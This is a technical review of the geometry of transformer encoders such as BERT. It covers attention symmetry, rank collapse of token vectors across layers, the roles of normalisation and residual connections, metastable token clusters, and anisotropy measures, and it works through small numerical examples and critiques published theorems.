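A strong diagonal could also account for much of BERT's symmetry, because diagonal entries belong entirely to M_s. In a 768 by 768 matrix whose other entries are random and unrelated, diagonal entries about 28 times as large as the rest would produce BERT-base's score of 0.51. In that case the high score would mean that tokens attend to similar tokens, and we couldn't infer from it whether training makes the scores between two different words more equal in both directions. Recalculating the score without the diagonal would help settle this.

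### Symmetric weights, asymmetric attention

Even a symmetric M doesn't normally give a symmetric attention matrix. In the three-token example, changing M to the symmetric matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and removing the query bias makes the scores the same in both directions, but softmax divides each row by a different sum.

| Token | weight on "not" | weight on "good" | weight on [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
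| "not" | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
| "good" | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| [SEP] | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |

An asymmetric attention map is weak evidence of asymmetric weights. "Not" and [SEP] have a score of 0 for each other, yet [SEP] gives "not" 0.468 of its attention and receives only 0.107 back, because only "not" has a strong match elsewhere. Without a key-only term, a symmetric M gives a symmetric attention matrix only if every row has the same softmax denominator. A key-only term adds another source of asymmetry and can produce a vertical line in the map by itself.

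Dahlem and colleagues split the attention matrix itself into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, after dividing each column by the square root of the total attention it receives. In their tests of whether attention patterns reveal false statements by language models, the symmetric part carried most of the useful signal. But their asymmetry measure combines the effects of M_a, the key-only term and softmax, so we can't compare it directly with the scores for M.

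It is possible to isolate the effect of M_a by going around a loop of three tokens. Multiply the attention weights from token 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, and divide by the product for the opposite route. Each row sum appears once above and once below the line and cancels. So do the key-only terms, since each token receives attention once on each route, and the symmetric scores. In BERT, this leaves

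log(A_12A_23A_31 / A_13A_32A_21) = (a_12 + a_23 + a_31)/4

where a_ij = x_iM_ax_jᵀ. If M is symmetric, the result is zero for every loop, as it is for the table above. The original toy head, which has no division by 8, gives −4 for the loop from "not" to "good" to [SEP] and back. Applied to BERT's attention matrices, this test would show how much the antisymmetric part affects attention between the tokens of actual texts, which the size of M_a alone does not.

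## Do stacked attention layers make all token vectors alike?

An attention head's weighted averages usually differ from each other less than the original vectors do. If an encoder only averaged, its token vectors would move closer together in every layer and end up identical. This is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has a rank of at most 1.

Rank collapse makes the token vectors within a single text alike. A classifier that reads only the final [CLS] vector could still work, because the vector shared by all the tokens in a positive film review could differ from the one shared in a negative review. But a BERT whose final vectors had fully collapsed could not do its pre-training task of recovering masked words, because it would make the same prediction at every masked position in a text.

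### Averaging two tokens

Suppose two tokens have the vectors x₁ and x₂, the attention rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the value weights and output projection leave vectors unchanged. The head outputs are 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. They keep the same mean as the original vectors, but their difference shrinks to 0.6(x₁ − x₂). After 12 such layers, about 0.2% of the original difference remains (0.6¹² ≈ 0.002).

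With a residual connection, the results are 1.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ and 0.2x₁ + 1.8x₂. The difference between the vectors is 1.6 times as large, but their mean doubles, so the difference relative to the mean falls to 0.8 times its previous value. After 12 layers, about 7% of this relative difference is left (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). In this example, the residual connection slows the convergence but doesn't stop it.

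In a real head, the attention weights depend on the token vectors. As the tokens become more alike, so do their attention rows, which speeds up the averaging. A simple example has two tokens, the numbers 0.5 and −0.5, and the score for each pair is their product. The weights are recomputed in every layer, and there is no residual connection. If the tokens differ by D, the next layer reduces the difference to D tanh(D²/4), or about D³/4 when D is small.

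| Layers | Difference, attention rows fixed | Difference, attention recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.000000012 |

How quickly the token vectors become alike depends heavily on the size of the query and key weights. If we multiply the attention scores by 20, each token puts nearly all of its attention on itself, and the difference between token vectors is still 0.999 after 12 layers.

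### The theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this cubic shrinking also occurs in networks with many tokens and heads but no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They split the token matrix into X = 1xᵀ + R, where every row of 1xᵀ is the same vector, chosen to make the remainder R as small as possible. The distance r(X) from X to a matrix of identical rows is the size of R, measured by taking the row and column sums of the absolute values of its entries, then the geometric mean of the largest row sum and the largest column sum.

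With the token matrix split into 1xᵀ + R, the attention scores are (1xᵀ + R)M(1xᵀ + R)ᵀ, which expands into four terms. Two are constant along each row, so softmax removes them. A third, 1xᵀMRᵀ, depends only on the key, so it is the same in every row. Only RMRᵀ can make the attention rows differ, and it scales with the square of R's size. When R is small, these rows are therefore nearly the same, and averaging R with them leaves differences of roughly the cube of R's size.

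For one layer, this gives the bound r(output) ≤ c r(X)³. Applying it L times gives

r(output) ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) r(X)^(3^L),  with c = 4κH/√d_k,

where H is the number of heads and d_k is the dimension of a head. The number κ is an upper limit, valid for every head, on the size of the query-key matrix M times the size of the combined value and output weights. The convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent itself triples with each layer.

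Dong and colleagues state the condition for convergence as c < 1 for inputs with a small r, but these two requirements can be combined. Multiplying the one-layer bound by √c shows that the value of √c r after each layer is at most the cube of its value before, so the bound tends to zero if c r(X)² < 1 and grows without limit if c r(X)² > 1. After 12 layers, the bound on √c r is its initial value raised to the power 3¹² = 531,441, so the bound is either extremely small or too large to be useful.

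The bound is useless for BERT. Suppose a text has 128 tokens and the 768 entries of each vector differ from the shared vector by about 0.8 on average. Then r is about 250, and the condition requires c to be below 1/63,000. With 12 heads of dimension 64, c equals 6κ, so κ would have to be below 0.000003. Trained weights are far larger than that. A network that fails the condition can still collapse. In the example with tokens 0.5 and −0.5, c r² is 2, and the tokens still converge almost at once. Dong and colleagues describe their bound as pessimistic compared with their experiments.

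### Paths through the layers

To extend the proof from one head to several, they rewrite the whole network as a sum. Each layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so multiplying out all the layers gives one term for every way of choosing a head in each layer:

output = Σ A_L ⋯ A_1 X W_1 ⋯ W_L + 1bᵀ.

Here A_l is the attention matrix of the head chosen in layer l, and W_l combines its value weights with its part of the output projection. The biases together contribute only 1bᵀ, which is the same for every token. A network the size of BERT-base has 12¹² ≈ 9 trillion such paths. Each path is a network with one head per layer and collapses, so their sum does too. The paths are not independent, because the attention matrices in later layers depend on the outputs of all heads in earlier ones.

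Residual connections let a path skip layers, which raises the number of paths to 13¹² ≈ 23 trillion. One of these skips every layer, 144 use exactly one head, and 9,504 use two. About 38% use a head in every one of the 12 layers. Dong and colleagues suggest that the short paths prevent collapse because they involve little averaging.

They tested the idea on small networks with six layers and two or three heads per layer, trained on three tasks: memorising random labels for the tokens of 500 sentences, sorting letters, and finding which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. After training, they sampled paths of a given length and made predictions from the sum of those paths alone. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Long paths therefore carry little information on their own, but the network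 might still need them to correct the errors of short ones.

In the two-token example, paths of intermediate length contribute most. With the residual connection, the difference between the tokens after 12 layers is 1.6¹² ≈ 281 times the original difference. Weighted by contribution, the average path uses 4.5 layers. The direct path, which skips every layer, contributes 1 of the 281, and the path that uses all 12 layers contributes 0.002.

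### Tests on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet

Dong and colleagues also measured r in three models: BERT, ALBERT (which reuses one layer's weights at every depth) and XLNet (which learns by predicting tokens in shuffled order). They ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model, before and after training, and divided r by the size of the layer's output. All the networks collapsed quickly when the residual connections were removed, but the complete networks did not.

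Feed-forward blocks alone did not seem to slow the collapse. In theory they can, because they can stretch small differences between tokens, and the bound grows with the amount of stretching they allow. Dong and colleagues warn against relying on this part of the test, because removing the residual connections from a trained network gives its feed-forward blocks inputs unlike any they received in training. Retraining might restore some of their effect.

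### Layer normalisation and rank

BERT normalises its token vectors twice in every layer, so a theory of collapse has to account for normalisation. Each time, BERT divides each row of the token matrix by a different number, which no fixed weight matrix can imitate. Dong and colleagues concluded that normalisation plays no role, arguing that its effect can be absorbed into the weights, but their formula divides the columns instead of the rows, and a weight matrix can do that.

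It is easier to treat the steps separately. Subtracting the mean of each token vector's entries multiplies the token matrix by a fixed matrix:

X → X(I − 11ᵀ/d)

where 1 is now the all-ones vector with d = 768 entries. The multiplication removes the component along the all-ones vector and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The rank of X therefore falls by at most one, and it falls only if the all-ones vector lies in the row space, the set of all weighted sums of the token vectors. For example, the token vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have rank 2, and their sum is a multiple of (1, 1). Centring turns them into (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which have rank 1.

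Dividing each row by its standard deviation doesn't change the rank, and neither does the learned scale unless the scale has a zero entry. The learned shift adds the same vector to every token, which can raise or lower the rank by at most one. A BERT text has at most 512 tokens, so its row space has at most 512 dimensions out of 768 and would normally not contain the all-ones vector.

Bonino and colleagues try to prove that normalisation never changes the rank. They correctly show that centring can't raise it. To show that centring can't lower it either, they use the standard result that adding a matrix of rank 1 lowers the rank by at most one, but they then write "less than one" without ruling out a drop of exactly one. Centring the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) lowers the rank from 2 to 1.

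Cirrincione, a co-author of that paper, later excluded this case with an explicit assumption and made a stronger claim about affine rank. Affine rank is the dimension of the smallest flat (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the token vectors. It suits the study of collapse better because it is zero exactly when all the tokens are identical. According to Cirrincione's theorem, normalisation preserves affine rank exactly if no token vector is constant, no learned scale is zero, the all-ones vector is outside the row space, and the list of the tokens' standard deviations is outside the column space of the centred matrix.

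The theorem is false as stated, because affine rank can rise. For example, the token vectors (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2) satisfy all four conditions and lie on a line, so their affine rank is 1. Normalisation rescales them to equal-length multiples of (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Three different vectors of equal length can't lie on one line, so the affine rank rises to 2. The proof shows only that affine rank can't fall. The theorem's other claim, that ordinary rank stays the same, is correct under these conditions if there is no learned shift.

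Cirrincione also writes that the condition on the standard deviations holds whenever a text has more tokens than the vectors have entries, and calls this the common case, but it never occurs in BERT-base. When the centred vectors of a BERT text are linearly independent, the condition always fails, even though rescaling keeps the vectors independent and the affine rank doesn't change.

Normalisation applies the same operation to every token vector, so identical vectors stay identical. It can also make different vectors identical. For example, (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0) differ only in length, which normalisation removes.

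### Normalisation and the speed of collapse

Rank counts dimensions and says nothing about how fast the tokens approach each other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, studied the speed, using the distance between the token vectors and their mean. Without normalisation or residual connections, and with value weights whose products stay bounded, they proved that this distance after t layers is at most

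C(1 − ε^r)^(t/r)

where C is a constant, ε is the smallest attention weight between tokens that may attend to each other, and r is the number of layers that information from the best-placed token needs to reach all the others. In BERT every token reaches every other in one layer, so r = 1. With 128 tokens, ε is at most 1/128, which guarantees a fall of less than 1% per layer and about 9% over 12 layers. The guarantee covers many more networks than Dong and colleagues' theorem does, but at BERT's depth it is very weak.

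Limiting attention to nearby tokens increases r and slows the guaranteed collapse. This should help ModernBERT somewhat, though its layers that attend to the whole text let any token reach any other within three layers.

Wu and colleagues then added a simplified normalisation that rescales each token vector to length 1 without centring it. The tokens still converge exponentially to one point if the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they only rotate or reflect vectors. Using other value matrices, Wu and colleagues constructed networks in which the tokens settle into arrangements of any rank from 1 to the maximum. They also proved that suitable value matrices prevent complete collapse for typical inputs.

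In the two-token example, let the tokens be (a, b) and (a, −b), with the same attention rows as before. Attention multiplies the second entry by 0.6. A value matrix that keeps the first entry the same and multiplies the second by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 cancels this effect, so the tokens don't change. Wu and colleagues' bound without normalisation excludes such a matrix because its repeated products grow without limit. With normalisation, the vectors keep a fixed length whatever the matrix, so a trained model could use such a matrix.

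These results are consistent with the analysis of rank. Normalisation by itself hardly affects the number of dimensions the token vectors span, but it changes which value matrices a deep network can use, and those matrices determine whether the vectors converge.

### Do residual connections prevent collapse?

Cirrincione claims that residual connections generically prevent token vectors from becoming alike, even without the feed-forward block. Dong and colleagues had already called residual connections crucial, but Cirrincione describes them as offering the feed-forward block as the remedy and presents the claim as a correction. The paper does add a theorem that, for almost every token matrix X with less than full rank, X plus its attention output has a higher rank than X.

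"Almost every" means all matrices except a set of zero volume. But matrices with less than full rank have zero volume in the space of all token matrices, so the statement would hold for them no matter what attention did to them. For the statement to be meaningful for these matrices, the proof would need to measure volume within the set of matrices of a given rank, which it doesn't do.

Even an improved theorem would need an exception for the case where all token vectors are identical. Any weighted average of identical value vectors is the same vector, so attention gives every token the same output. The residual connection then adds the same vector to each token, and normalisation and the feed-forward block treat every token the same way. Because BERT adds position vectors only at the input, the token vectors stay identical in all later layers, despite the residual connections.

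Exact rank is also less useful than measures of closeness for detecting collapse. The matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) has full rank, although its rows are almost the same. The attention matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) is invertible, so it never lowers the rank of the token matrix, even without a residual connection. Dong and colleagues proved that a distance approaches zero, which can happen even if the exact rank never changes. *KiteNorm* (2026), a study of normalisation, uses the average alignment between token vectors and reports that other measures, including Dong and colleagues', behave similarly in practice.

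The experiments with BERT, ALBERT and XLNet are therefore better evidence for residual connections than the theorem is. With a residual connection, the value weights can push tokens apart, but they don't always. If the value weight in the two-token example is −0.5 instead of 1, the first token becomes x₁ − 0.4x₁ − 0.1x₂ and the second becomes x₂ − 0.4x₂ − 0.1x₁. The difference between them is multiplied by 0.7 and their mean by 0.5, so the tokens move apart by a factor of 1.4 relative to their mean. Without the residual connection, the factor would be 0.6 for any nonzero value weight.

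Cirrincione argues that the feed-forward block has a different role, which is to create directions outside the span of the original token vectors, and that attention can't do this. But attention's value weights and output projection can rotate a vector out of that span, and the proof of the residual theorem relies on an example in which they do. Cirrincione also argues that attention is linear for very small changes in the input, but so is any smooth function, including BERT's feed-forward block.

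### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Rigollet and colleagues developed a model that does include a residual connection and normalisation. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews the results. The model treats tokens as particles on a sphere, because normalisation keeps their vectors at a fixed length, and it replaces the sequence of layers with continuous time. Each token x_i moves according to

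dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j A_ij x_j),  with A_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k).

The operator P_i removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere. The number β controls how sharply attention favours similar tokens. The model has one head and no feed-forward block. Its value matrix is the identity and its query-key matrix is a positive multiple of the identity, so its attention scores are symmetric and every token attracts every other.

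In three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and almost any starting positions, all the tokens converge to a single point. If they start in the same half of the sphere, their distance to that point shrinks exponentially. Random starting positions all lie in one half when there are no more tokens than dimensions, as in BERT-base with its 512 tokens and 768 dimensions.

How quickly the tokens converge depends on β. For two perpendicular tokens, the cosine similarity initially rises at a rate of 2/(e^β + 1) per unit of time, which corresponds roughly to one layer. The rate is 1 for β = 0 but only 0.0007 for β = 8, so at β = 8 the tokens would hardly move in 12 layers.

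With many tokens and a large β, this produces clusters. Tokens that start close together attend mostly to each other and contract into a tight group, in a time roughly proportional to β. The groups then barely move, because the attention between them is exponentially small. This state is metastable, meaning it looks stable for a long time but isn't permanent, and its duration grows exponentially with β. Eventually the two closest clusters merge while the others stay almost still, then the next two merge, and so on until one is left.

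On the sphere, the model is the same as a continuous version of mean-shift, a standard clustering algorithm that moves each data point towards the densest nearby region. Calculations for simplified cases suggest that the number of long-lived clusters grows roughly with the square root of β.

For a 12-layer encoder, the clusters are more relevant than the final collapse, because the network may end long before the clusters merge. Several clusters can still represent different parts of a text. But the model's β has no direct counterpart in BERT, where each head has its own query-key matrix, so the theory doesn't predict how many clusters to expect.

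### The order of normalisation and the length of the text

In the particle model, nearly aligned tokens converge much faster when normalisation comes after the residual sum, as in BERT, than when it comes before each attention step, as in ModernBERT. The gap between their cosine similarity and 1 shrinks like e^(−2t) with BERT's order and like 1/t² with ModernBERT's.

The two-token example shows why. Suppose the tokens are nearly parallel and start with length 1. With BERT's order, each layer multiplies their relative difference by 0.8, so 0.07 of it is left after 12 layers. With ModernBERT's order, the attention output always has a length of about 1, while the running sum has length ℓ, which grows by about 1 per layer. Each layer multiplies the relative difference by (ℓ + 0.6)/(ℓ + 1), which is 0.8 in the first layer but 0.97 in the twelfth, so 0.40 of the difference is left after 12 layers.

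*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) examined networks that normalise in the same order as BERT but, like text generators, let tokens attend only to earlier ones. Before training, attention makes the token vectors more similar in every layer, while the feed-forward block makes them slightly less similar. During training, the gradient that could make them less similar decays exponentially as it travels back to the early layers. BERT may face the same risk because it normalises in the same order, but its 12 layers are evidently few enough for training to succeed.

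Long texts also speed up clustering if the sharpness of attention, β, stays fixed, because the weights spread over more tokens and approach an even average. Rigollet describes a threshold for very long texts in which all pairs of tokens have the same cosine similarity ρ. A single attention step without a residual connection makes all token directions the same if β is below log n/(1 − ρ), where n is the number of tokens, and leaves them almost unchanged if β is above it. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is about 12 for a text of 512 tokens and 18 for one of 8,192, ModernBERT's maximum. These values are a rough guide, since the theorem describes the limit of infinitely long texts.

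### Positions and value weights

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, allowed more general weights but left out normalisation, so tokens can move anywhere in space. They showed that the tokens' behaviour depends on the matrix B = M(Vᵀ)⁻¹, where V is the value matrix and M includes the division by √d_k. If B is symmetric, the distances between tokens never shrink when all its eigenvalues are positive and never grow when they are all negative. In the negative case, if M is also symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, all tokens shrink to zero. Pham and colleagues call this convergence, and they call movement off to infinity divergence.

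The terms "convergence" and "divergence" can be misleading in a discussion of rank collapse. In the two-token example with a residual connection, a value weight of 1 multiplies the distance between the tokens by 1.6 per layer, which is divergence, but their directions become more alike. A value weight of −0.5 multiplies the distance by 0.7, which is convergence, but the directions move apart. Pham and colleagues observe that diverging tokens form a few groups that move in the same direction. An encoder such as BERT rescales every token vector in each layer, so the tokens' directions matter rather than the distances between them.

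Their experiments constrained the weights to produce either convergence or divergence. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a text generator had a perplexity of 32.37 without constraints, 33.05 under convergence and 32.07 under divergence. DeiT, an image encoder, classified 71.80% of images correctly without constraints, 71.34% under convergence and 71.96% under divergence. These small but consistent differences suggest that value weights of the wrong sign do some harm, but they don't show whether rank collapse does.

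Position vectors of the kind BERT uses had little effect on these dynamics. Rotary positions, which ModernBERT uses, made token vectors lengthen and move apart faster in a trained model without normalisation or feed-forward blocks. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that rotary positions counteract convergence, but it doesn't show that the vectors keep pointing in different directions.

### The effect of training

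Most of these theories take the weights as given. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds training to a noisy version of the particle model. Attention is fixed and pulls tokens together, while training changes only the feed-forward blocks, with a penalty on large weights. In a deep network with optimal weights, the tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through most of the depth, and can leave the cluster near the end.

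The penalty explains why the tokens leave the cluster late. The loss depends only on their final arrangement, and attention would undo any early move out of the cluster. Keeping the penalty low therefore means leaving the early layers to attention and using large feed-forward weights only at the end. The tokens leave the cluster only if this lowers the loss, so they can stay together if the task allows it.

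Isobe and colleagues simulated 64 particles on a circle. The three phases appeared in all 20 runs of their reference setting, and the middle phase grew longer as they made the network deeper. They didn't test the prediction on trained encoders. A BERT classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so training it would do less to separate the other tokens' final vectors than training a model to recover masked words.

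### Clusters in trained models

The most direct evidence from a trained encoder in Rigollet's review comes from ALBERT-xlarge. Histograms of the similarity between token vectors are fairly spread out at first, then concentrate near 1 as the model's layer is applied up to 48 times. The trained model normally applies it 24 times, so the later histograms come from a deeper network than the one people use.

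*Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended this test to three encoders (BERT-base, ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge) and four sizes of the generator GPT-2. The inputs ranged from about 23 to 489 tokens and included English prose, text in another language, code and mathematical notation. The measures included the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the token matrix's singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and k if they spread evenly over k dimensions.

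| Model | Type | Highest share of pairs above 0.9 | Lowest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | encoder | about 1.0 | about 1.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | encoder | below 0.30 | above 55 |
| GPT-2 small | generator | 0.87 to 0.97 | about 1.6 |

In all seven models, including BERT-base, some tokens became very similar, and the arrangement of the tokens then stayed nearly constant over several layers before changing again. This fits the idea of long-lived clusters. The tokens collapsed almost completely in ALBERT-base but not in ALBERT-xlarge. The experiment applied the ALBERT layers up to 48 or 60 times, but ALBERT-base was trained with only 12 applications, so its collapse may not reflect normal use.

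*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) also found partial collapse in the generator GPT-2 Medium and in an image encoder. Many token vectors reached a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, but others remained distinct.

Two of the LessWrong results count against the particle model as an explanation. ALBERT-base with random weights did not form clusters, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them, at least not with ordinary starting weights. Under the particle model, the sum of exp(β x_i · x_j) over all pairs of tokens should also never fall from one layer to the next, but it fell between at least two consecutive layers in every trained model and for every text. Trained layers evidently push some tokens apart, as the negative value weight did in the two-token example, although the feed-forward blocks could also be responsible.

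The post attributes the speed of collapse to the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix. That conclusion depends heavily on comparing the two sizes of ALBERT, which also differ in other ways. High similarity also doesn't prove that tokens attract each other, since a large component shared by all the vectors would raise every cosine similarity even if the tokens had never moved towards each other.

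## Do the token vectors lie in a narrow cone?

BERT tends to give tokens from unrelated texts vectors that point in similar directions, even though those tokens never attend to each other. Researchers call this tendency anisotropy and usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between the vectors of tokens picked at random from many texts. The average is about 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. Anisotropy differs from rank collapse, which concerns only the tokens of a single text.

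### Random words with similar vectors

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the word vectors of BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. For each layer, he averaged the cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,000 words sampled at random from sentences in semantic similarity tests. In BERT, the average was above zero in every layer and generally rose with depth, but it was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in making a word's vector depend on its context, or at least a by-product of it.

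The term "narrow cone", which papers often use for such vectors, is an exaggeration for BERT. If every vector makes the same angle θ with a common axis and the vectors are otherwise unrelated, the average cosine between them is cos²θ. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports a highest value for BERT of 0.506, in layer 11, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. XLNet's 0.981 corresponds to 8 degrees, which is narrow.

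Ethayarajh also tested whether words in the same sentence are more alike than random words, by taking the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector of its sentence and subtracting the average cosine between random pairs. In BERT, this difference was above 0.20 in nearly every layer and mostly decreased through the upper layers. But each word's vector is included in its sentence's mean, which raises the first average. In a ten-word sentence whose words are no more alike than random ones, the difference is 0.33 if the average cosine between random pairs is 0.2, and 0.24 if it is 0.5. Rising anisotropy could therefore produce much of this pattern by itself.

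### One coordinate out of 768

The cosine between two BERT-base vectors is a sum of 768 products, one per dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel used this to measure how much each dimension contributes to the high average cosine. They ran Wikipedia text through the models in 128-token pieces and sampled 500,000 pairs of vectors. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributed 88.4% of the average, and the next largest contributed 0.3%. They call such dimensions "rogue".

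If two unit vectors come independently from a distribution with mean m, their expected cosine is m · m = ‖m‖². An average cosine can therefore reflect only the direction of m, with each dimension contributing the square of one entry of m. Some researchers conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space, but the average would reflect a single direction in any space. The surprising result is that in BERT, m lies within about 20 degrees of a single coordinate axis.

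The other 767 dimensions contribute 0.059 to the average. If the rogue dimension took up the same share of every vector, deleting it would leave an average cosine of about 0.11. That is similar to the 0.10 and 0.13 that Timkey and van Schijndel found for GloVe and Word2Vec, older models that give each word one fixed vector.

If the rogue dimension had the same value for every token, it would hardly change which pairs of tokens are more similar than others. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained 99.9% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's input layer, 21.3% in layer 12, and only 4.6% in layer 11. The rogue dimension in layer 11 therefore varies from token to token and largely determines which tokens count as similar.

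When Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero, the "rogue" dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most changed the predicted words, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in other models. The rogue dimensions were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation. They may well be the dimensions in which Bondarenko and colleagues found extreme activations, which also occurred mostly at [SEP] and punctuation.

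Removing BERT's outlier dimensions damaged the model in 2021 work cited by *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). For comparing vectors, Timkey and van Schijndel instead recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality in the later layers disappeared.

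### An even spread around an off-centre mean

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so it can be high even when the vectors are spread evenly around their own mean. The vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 0) have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.93. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are spread evenly around the origin.

If the vectors form several clusters, subtracting one overall mean is not enough, because the differences between the cluster centres still dominate. Cai and colleagues studied this case in 2021 and, according to Parupudi's summary, found that the vectors form clusters and curved surfaces that are more even locally than they appear overall.

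Measures other than average cosine are also doubtful. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Rudman and colleagues that found several common measures of isotropy (an even spread over directions) unreliable, and notes that some published conclusions depend on them. Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore instead. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025), IsoScore compares the normalised covariance matrix of the vectors with the identity matrix. It runs from 0, for a very uneven spread, to 1, for an even one. Covariance describes spread around the mean, so the four vectors in the example get a perfect IsoScore despite their average cosine of 0.93.

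Trained models show similar disagreements. Parupudi measured 19 encoders, including text generators used to produce vectors. Each text had one vector, usually the average of its token vectors.

| Model | Average cosine | IsoScore | Variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.064 | 1.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.068 | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 0.029 | 8.4% |
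| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.118 | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.004 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 41.1% |

By average cosine, E5-large is more anisotropic than BERT-base, and Mistral-7B is less anisotropic. IsoScore reverses both comparisons. BERT's largest dimension looks much less important here than in Timkey and van Schijndel's results, perhaps because its value varies with punctuation and position, and averaging over a text evens out that variation.

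Which measure of anisotropy to use depends on the purpose. Parupudi tested cosine against 18 alternatives on seven datasets to find out when it is a poor way to compare texts. Across the models, the advantage of the best alternative had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest dimension, 0.69 with average cosine and about 0.55 with IsoScore. For the nine models with the most concentrated variance, which include BERT-base, removing the ten leading directions cut the advantage of the alternatives by 87%, while removing ten random directions cut it by 10%. These results concern similarity scores and don't show that anisotropy harms classification, because a trained classifier can give a dominant direction a small weight.

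### How many dimensions do the vectors use?

The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates needed to describe them without losing much information. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when crumpled. Researchers estimate this number in many ways, and the estimates for BERT range from below 20 to several hundred.

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, subtracts the mean vector, takes the singular values λ of the result and computes

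(Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

To estimate how many directions the token vectors vary in, we can subtract their mean, then divide the square of the sum of the singular values by the sum of their squares. Two equal singular values give 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. Hadfield passed samples of 512 tokens through BERT-base and found that the estimate fell steadily from about 380 at the input to about 120 after the last layer. Since the calculation subtracts the mean, a component shared by all the tokens can't explain the fall; the vectors also vary in fewer directions in later layers.

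But the samples were tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary rather than from real text. BERT never reads such lists in training, and they contain far more rare words than ordinary prose. The starting value also depends on the sample size, because 512 vectors can't vary in more than 511 directions. For BERT's input word vectors, the estimate rose from about 84 with 100 tokens to about 650 with 10,000. The decline across the layers is more informative than the first or last value because the sample size stayed the same, but someone should repeat the measurement on real text.

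Other estimates are much lower. Parupudi's participation ratio uses the same kind of formula but replaces singular values with variances, which are squares, so the largest ones count for more. For BERT-base it gives 6.5% of the 768 dimensions, or about 50. The participation ratio is almost the same measure as IsoScore, and the two differ by at most 0.002 for all 19 models, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

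Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated dimension with TwoNN, a local method that compares each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the vectors fill m dimensions evenly, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds x with probability x^(−m), so its median is 2^(1/m). The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first on a flat sheet, where m = 2, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions. For 10,000 Wikipedia texts and BERT-large, they estimated 20.8 dimensions for the [CLS] vectors and 17.6 for the averages of the token vectors.

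A set of vectors can have few dimensions locally and still bend through many directions overall, so TwoNN's figures don't contradict the larger ones. TwoNN's figures also describe one vector per text, not individual tokens. IsoScore is 0.019 for the [CLS] vectors and 0.097 for the averages, so by that measure the averages are spread more evenly, although TwoNN gives them the lower dimension.

### The cone index

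Bonino and colleagues propose a measure of their own, the cone index, which is the length of the sum of all token vectors in a layer:

I = ‖x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n‖.

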